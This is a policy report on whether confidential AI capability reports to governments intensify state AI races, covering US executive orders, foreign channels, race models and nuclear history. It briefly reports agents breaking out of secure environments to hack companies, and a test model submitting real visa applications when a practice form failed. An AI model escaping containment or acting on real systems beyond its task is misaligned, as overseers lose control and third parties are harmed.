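# Does confidential reporting of AI capabilities to home governments intensify racing between states?

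## What do AI developers tell their own governments in confidence?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now tell the US government a good deal about those models before they tell the public. They share test results, brief officials, and let government scientists try a model before its release. The usual reason is safety. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do a lot of damage, and the people who defend hospitals and power grids want some warning. But the same test results also show how capable the model is. An official who worries about accidents may be reassured that somebody checked, while a strategist may conclude that the country is six months ahead of its rival, or six months behind, and should act on it. This report examines whether such reporting, however sensible at home, makes governments race each other harder.

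In the firm-level race, companies compete, often within one country, to build more capable models first, while in the state-level race governments compete for national superiority in AI. A lead or lag is the gap in capability between two developers or two states, usually stated in months. The same measure can push the two races in different directions. A month of government testing before each release might ease the time pressure on OpenAI and Google as they compete. It also gives the US government a better view of the American lead than the Chinese government has.

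A confidential capability report is non-public information that a developer gives its home government about what a model can do. The home government is the government of the state where the developer is based, including its security and intelligence agencies. The report may be a table of scores, a briefing, or just access to the model so that officials can run their own tests.

Public disclosure makes the same information available to every government. In December 2025, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, published an assessment of leading models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish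 without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. A confidential report informs only the home government, though other governments may well know that it has learned something without knowing what.

Incident reports describe what a model did, but they often also reveal what it can do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, recall that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. An official who receives the details of such an incident learns both that control of the model failed and that the model is capable of hacking into companies.

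### The American channels before June 2026

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created the first American requirement for AI developers to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The requirement applied to any company training a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters as well.

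In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule to put this duty on a quarterly schedule. The bureau, which would have received the capability reports, also administers US export controls and so decides which technologies may leave the country. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

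That left the voluntary agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had each made in 2024 to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, test their major new models before and after release. The testers worked in NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

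The second limit eased in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up too. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, the timing was partly due to alarm in Washington over the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Because the arrangement is confidential, CAISI did not say what it had found.

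According to that announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safety guardrails so that its staff can test for national security risks. This is good testing practice, since guardrails that block dangerous requests also hide how well the model could carry them out. But it also shows the government something closer to the model's full strength than an ordinary customer sees. This matters a lot for the argument about states, because anyone planning to use the model against an adversary would need the same knowledge as a safety tester.

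### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a policy that is meant to serve both national security and "our global AI dominance", so it concerns both the worried official and the strategist introduced at the start of this section.

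Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a procedure. The Pentagon was to work through the head of the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security through the head of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Commerce Department, whose testers had done most of this work until then, has only a consulting role.

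The procedure starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations. The officials also set a threshold on it, and a model that reaches that threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself contains no number or definition. Cyber skill is the only criterion, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but not at hacking would not be covered.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The NSA gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems, so the director runs an agency with an obvious professional interest in such models. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning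 much about why.

Developers take part in the procedure voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, so the conversation can begin well before the model is finished. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The company and the government choose them together. The government's head start over the public also includes any time between the partners' access and public release, so it can exceed 30 days.

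The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A strict limit on use would let the NSA test a model but forbid it to do anything else with what it learned. However, the order does not define the limit or settle whether testers may pass findings to military planners. Section 5 adds the standard clause that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer that thought the government had misused its information would have to rely on a separate contract or on other law, such as trade secret statutes.

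The companies may also tell the government more than the order asks. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Their answers would begin to show officials how a developer reached its level of capability, whereas a test score shows only the level.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer could decline to take part. It is harder to judge how free the companies are to refuse, because in the same month the administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, and the other developers will have noticed. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum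 11, on the security agencies' own use of frontier models.

### A framework that nobody outside may read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August 2026. On Monday 3 August the White House said that it had finished the framework on time and would not publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft and that officials claimed to be talking to "many more" companies, without naming them. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the White House also withheld the framework, which is unclassified. An official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

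The Next Web called the result a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. "Gating" slightly overstates the evidence, since the order still allows a developer to refuse. But companies cannot publicly challenge the arrangement, and nobody outside it, including American voters and foreign governments, can check how many models the NSA director has designated, how high the bar for designation is, or what the agencies have promised not to do with their access. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that same week that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

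### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, so official statements since then refer to "SI companies". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members. Its first case came on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is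 Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

The force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement telling all developers that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the statement in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the developers, but no statute. For now, the duty seems to rest on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House, which may well be enough.

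The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system for the developers. The system is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety rules) and other problems. The members discussed no new laws or rules. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, though officials had called reporting compulsory within the same week.

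CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that, around the same time, three senior officials from CAISI, the civilian testing agency, would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Michael's reporting system was apparently still unfinished in early December. Hoefer, writing on 3 November, described it as an assignment. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The Super Intelligence Force met six companies on 3 December to discuss the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls. CNA's *US administration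 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives deadlines for external auditors and board committees but none for the reporting system. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that the force's 120-day remit reportedly includes how companies report incidents, so the design may not arrive until the force makes its recommendations in February.

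Congress could replace these arrangements. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make pre-release access compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their covered models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. Even under this compulsory system, the information would go to an intelligence agency, although the Commerce Department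 would write the rules.

### Who receives such information elsewhere

In the United Kingdom the recipient is a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science and technology ministry and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. But Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. (Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American.) The institute therefore gets its information mostly from foreign companies, and only as long as their home government allows it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official gave the reason that "they're American companies", according to a Politico report quoted in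 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 12 October Washington had reversed its position, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, welcomed the change but said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office handles the notifications and must keep business secrets confidential. The office is a civilian regulator, and the Commission has no agency comparable to the NSA. It is also a foreign regulator to the American companies that build most of these models.

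Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI services able to shape public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filings largely cover what a model will say to the public, so they are a poor guide to how well it can hack. The administration is a civilian regulator, but it is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation in the country to support intelligence work. Outsiders can mostly only guess whether Chinese developers also brief the security services on unreleased models.

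On the public record, the United States is the exception because its newest formal channel leads directly to a signals intelligence agency. This difference may matter less than it appears, since a civilian ministry can pass what it learns to its own government's intelligence agencies, and the public would rarely hear of it.

### How a report could affect other states

There are several routes by which a confidential report to one government could change what other governments do:

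- Officials learn how large their country's lead or lag is, and speed up or slow down accordingly.
- They fund the developer, direct its work or take it over.
- The armed forces or intelligence agencies put the reported capability to use.
- The government restricts exports of the model, or foreigners' access to it.
- The report leaks, or a rival's spies steal it.
- Developers slant what they tell officials in order to win favourable policy, and officials act on the slanted version.
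- The government uses the reports to slow its own companies down, and rivals either relax or catch up.
- Rivals know that the reports exist, cannot read them and prepare for the worst. This would be a case of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

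## What do race models predict when a state learns where it stands?

Since 2013 economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several mathematical models of races to develop a dangerous technology. In most of these models a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but too few precautions may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. A confidential capability report changes what one competitor knows about its lead or lag. The models disagree about whether knowing more makes a race worse. A government that learns it is far ahead can usually be careful without losing the race, while one that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the report says, and also on whether the rival finds out and responds.

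### How much safety a lead can buy

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The competitors in the model are teams of developers, but they could equally be states. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

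The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because nobody uses their AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care which team wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

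Now suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that one leads by D. The leader chooses a safety of s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap of D by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − D, which is the most it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower gets 1 − e with probability s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

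s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles in both cases, to 0.8 and 0.2.

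In this model, everyone is better off when a government learns that it is far ahead, and worse off when it learns that the race is close. But this holds only if the follower also knows the size of the gap. A follower that wrongly believes it is close may take risks to overtake the leader even when it has no real chance.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

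| Enmity and maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With a higher µ, capability counts for more and cutting corners for less, so the risk is lower. In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capability, including their own. In the top row, two such teams both choose a safety of 0.5. Once each team learns its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that number, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team can win only against an even weaker one, so it rarely benefits from its precautions and gives them up for a better chance of winning.

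When teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Two strong teams with nearly equal capabilities take almost no precautions, while a weak team may take many if its rival is weaker still.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when enmity is moderate and capability counts for little, two teams that know everything are safer than two teams that each know only their own capability (third row). The abstract's general claim that danger increases the more the teams know about each other is therefore too strong, and the paper qualifies it later.

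A report on home developers gives a government private information. If both governments started out knowing nothing and both then received such reports, the risk in the top row would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. That increase probably considerably overstates what a report adds, because every major government can already read published test results and use the models its companies sell. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that ignorance was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but that argument is much weaker now that governments can test working models.

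### When only one side knows

A government that receives reports on its own developers may also have intelligence on its rival's. It then knows both sides' capabilities, while the rival may know only its own. None of the three conditions covers this case, because in each of them every team has the same amount of information. The example below uses Armstrong and colleagues' rules but is not a published result.

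In this example, the home side has a capability of 0.8, and the rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Enmity is 1, and the rival takes no precautions, so its score equals its capability. If the home side chooses a level of precaution s without knowing the rival's capability, it wins with probability 0.8 − s, and its AI then works with probability s. The product s(0.8 − s) is largest at s = 0.4, where the chance of a safe outcome is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

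If the home side learns the rival's capability, it can choose as much safety as its lead allows. Against a rival at 0.3 it can choose just under 0.5, and against a rival at 0.7 just under 0.1. When the rival is above 0.8, the home side cannot win. Averaged over all possible rivals, the chance of a safe outcome is 32 per cent, twice what it is without the information.

But this rival is already as unsafe as it can be, so nothing the home side learns can make it more reckless. The result changes if the rival also chooses its own level of safety. When each side knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability, as in the private-information condition. The home side then wins 80 per cent of the time with a safety level of 0.4, and the rival wins the other 20 per cent with an average safety level of 0.45. The overall chance of a safe outcome is therefore 41 per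 cent.

If the home side secretly learns the rival's capability and the rival behaves as before, the home side can beat every possible rival while still taking precautions that average 0.55. The chance of a safe outcome then rises to 55 per cent. But if the rival also learns the home side's capability, and each knows that the other knows, both follow the D/e rule and the chance falls to 34 per cent, which is lower than when neither knew the other's capability.

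In this example, the home government's knowledge makes the world safer only as long as the rival does not react to it. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, however, moving from private to public information would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 55 to 59 per cent. The example leaves out a likely case in which the rival knows that the home government has received a report but cannot read it. Analysing that case requires a signalling model, in which one side draws conclusions from what the other does.

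### What luck changes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but real research involves a lot of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model and added luck to it. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. Each has a random capability and chooses its safety, and its performance, k, is again the one minus the other. The first state now wins with probability

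exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how strongly performance determines who wins. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, whatever the states do. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and more than 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, luck no longer affects the outcome and the leader's safety again becomes D/e.

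Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. They also found that states are always at least as safe with no information as with private information, which agrees with the earlier paper. But whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that.

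Luck matters so much under public information because the danger there comes from close races. When two states are level and luck plays little part, either can win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, so both keep cutting. When luck plays a large part, the same cut hardly improves a state's odds, and both soon become more careful. Under private information, a state does not know whether the race is close, so its choice changes more slowly as the role of luck grows.

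It is hard to say which side of the line AI falls on. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, and the figure of 6 holds only for the values in that simulation. Even at those values, the difference between the conditions can be tiny. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether information is private or public. The more robust conclusion is that more information can make races either more or less dangerous.

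A capability report may also change how decisive a government believes the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to speed it up. A government that regularly receives test scores showing steady progress might likewise conclude that extra effort reliably produces a lead.

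Enmity can change too. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it may be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner great power. From a report that a model can break into well-defended networks, officials learn more about what they would lose if the other side had it first. By the D/e rule, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety of 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5 but only 0.4 at an enmity of 1. So a government could become less careful even after a report that its country is well ahead, if officials also concluded from the report that the prize was larger than they had thought.

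Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. But the Americans were acting on a wrong estimate of their rival, not without one. The case is a better warning about having reliable reports on one's own weapons but poor intelligence on the other side's.

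They contrast it with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites. The United States made its delayed satellite project a priority again and launched its first satellite four months later. This fits the prediction that both sides speed up when a race is publicly known to be close, though they concede that the space race was less dangerous than many other technology races.

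Luck also gives a distant laggard some chance of winning, so a large lead calms a race less than the D/e rule suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 analysis by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A hostile state that learns it is far behind may believe it can win only by taking a large risk.

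The size of the gap may also decide whether the two sides can make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a pact in which the laggard gives up one line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race this way only if the gap lies within a middle range. A government that knew the gap could better judge whether such an offer was worth making.

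### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race that unfolds over time. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Beyond a certain level of technology, each firm would like to stop if the other did too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

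If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is delayed, the rival pulls ahead of the firm that stopped first, and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may want to stop first, and both can end up racing until disaster is certain. This is the worst of several possible outcomes, and in others both firms still stop. If the delay is short, they always stop, and their average overshoot past the point they would not cross with immediate detection is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

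In one numerical example, endless racing becomes possible only when the average detection delay is more than 15 times the average time the race would last before a disaster. Even fairly slow detection would therefore be enough to rule out endless racing, provided each firm trusts the other to be rational.

But if each firm suspects that its rival might keep going no matter what, faster detection has two opposite effects. It rewards a firm for stopping first, because a rational rival soon follows. It also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival has definitely stopped, and if both firms wait for this, neither stops. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm thinks the other has only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the firms may still stop together. Between 2.3 and about 0.56 units, they always race to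 disaster, and below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even if a larger one would help.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves to stay level with safety research. The paper then adds a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model, at which point its rival can observe it.

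A firm that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead before the other firm notices. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a four-month delay in detection gives the cheat a lead equal to two months' work at full speed. Whether the firms can still sustain a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. They can sustain one despite any delay if the danger is high, but not at any delay if it is low. In between, they can sustain one only if the delay is short enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. Racing remains a possible outcome in all three cases, so even a short delay does not guarantee cooperation.

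Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. A confidential report to the home government does not have this effect between states. Under Executive Order 14409, Washington may learn about an American model before its release, but Beijing still has to wait for the release or spy. If a company postpones its release while the government tests the model, Beijing waits even longer. The testing would help cooperation only if the government let its rival see some of the results.

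### How far the assumptions hold

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models a race between two states, justifies using only two players by the concentration of computing power and talent. This may explain why it leaves out most countries, but not why it treats each country as one player. The US government receives the reports, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide how careful to be. A government that learns it has a comfortable lead and wants more safety has to persuade or compel several companies that are also racing each other.

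In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent with no information, and from 67 to 83 per cent with either private or public information. These figures apply when every team is equally hostile to every other, whereas an American company may mind losing to another American company less than its government minds losing to China. Still, they suggest that a national lead provides less safety when several companies share it.

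The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel also assume that a competitor can become safer only by slowing down. Some precautions take time, such as a month of testing before release. Others slow developers much less. If a government uses a report to warn hospitals and power companies about a new hacking technique, they can repair their systems while the developer keeps working. If each unit of safety reduced speed by half as much as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the leader's safety would be 2D/e instead of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. Their model therefore probably understates the benefits of reporting when the government uses the information well for defense.

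*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* partly avoids this assumption, because safety research in its model advances regardless of what the firms do. Faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, the firms can still end up racing each other if the danger is low enough.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which is strange if the disaster could be human extinction. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption and let states choose between pausing and racing, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both states prefer to pause out of self-interest. At some lower levels of harm, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Making disaster worse also increases the leader's safety under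 the D/e rule. If a disaster is worth −C instead of 0, the leader's safety becomes D(1 + C)/e, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, setting C to 1 doubles the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

What officials believe about C may depend on the reports they receive. A report that a model escaped its test environment could convince them that a disaster would be worse, or more likely, than they had thought. It could also convince them that very powerful AI is feasible, and Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about feasibility encourages racing. Their model cannot predict which conclusion officials would draw from the report.

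Finally, the models measure capability with a single number, while real reports cover particular skills. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 tests only cyber operations. A country could be well ahead in hacking but only level with its rival in the research skills that determine who builds the next model. Suppose a government believes its lead is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, and that e = 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a better-informed rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The world is then safer than if the government had known the truth and chosen 0.1, but the government loses the race. Officials who understand this risk may treat any reported lead as smaller than it looks and choose less safety than the reported lead would support.

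## Does a government that knows it leads slow down or press its advantage?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution, because it can do so and still win. Real governments can instead try to widen their lead, use it against the rival, or stop the rival from ever catching up.

The argument for restraint is that states skimp on safety mainly because they fear losing the race. A government that learns from its developers that it is eight months ahead has less to fear, so it can spend some of those months on testing and repairs and still finish first. This assumes that the lead will last longer than the precautions take, that officials would notice a rival catching up in time to respond, and that they think the technology is dangerous enough to delay.

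The same report could also tempt a government to press its advantage, because a lead of eight months may be gone next year. If leading in AI brings great military or economic power, officials have good reason to extend the lead as insurance, exploit it while it lasts, or lock it in by denying rivals what they need to catch up. This argument depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, since few governments would run serious risks for slightly better software.

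The expected length of the lead matters to both arguments, but a long or short lead could support either one. Officials who expect to lead for 20 years have time to go slowly, but they have little reason to bargain. If they expect the lead to last only three years, they may want to use the advantage quickly, or trade it for an agreement while it still has value.

### The German bomb, 1944

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began out of fear that Germany would build one first. In late November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept Alsos searching, and in April 1945 it found a small German reactor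 that had never sustained a chain reaction.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down. On 30 December 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 because he no longer feared a German bomb, and historians usually count him as the only scientist who left for that reason.

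By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves was also thinking about the Soviet Union as the next rival. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, and he later wrote that he had wanted to keep the plant out of Soviet hands.

The Manhattan Project is evidence for the temptation argument, but it took place during a war. The United States had an immediate use for the weapon, and Groves had no postponed safety work that he could have finished with a few extra months. The case mostly shows that a programme begun out of fear of one rival can continue after that rival is no longer a threat.

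### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years.

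Bush and Conant, who expected a short lead, wanted international control of the bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, took Groves's estimate seriously. On 31 May 1945 he told the committee advising President Truman on the bomb that the country should push ahead as fast as possible to stay in front, while trying to improve relations with Moscow. According to the minutes, those present generally agreed.

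On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls. In July Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The Security Council never approved the plan.

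Historians still argue about whether the offer was sincere. It was a large offer for a country with a monopoly, but its terms let the United States keep its lead until every other country had submitted to inspection. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and was very unlikely to admit inspectors.

Meanwhile, the United States tried to keep its lead. A law of August 1946 ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, and in January 1947 British ministers decided to make their own. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to roughly 170 in 1949. It grew slowly at first, more because scientists were leaving and reactors had problems than because of restraint, and Truman did not learn how few bombs he had until April 1947. However, he never used the monopoly to attack the Soviet Union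 or to threaten it with a deadline.

Groves had estimated 20 years, but the Soviet Union built its first bomb in four, partly through espionage. As late as July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. A government that had planned to use its lead to work on safety would have run out of time without knowing it.

### The missile gap and Cuba, 1957 to 1962

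Khrushchev's boasts had helped convince many Americans in the late 1950s that they were far behind in long-range missiles. In June 1961 a US intelligence estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. But photographs from the Corona satellites, which had returned their first film in August 1960, repeatedly showed no missiles at suspected sites. In September 1961 the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still above the actual number of four.

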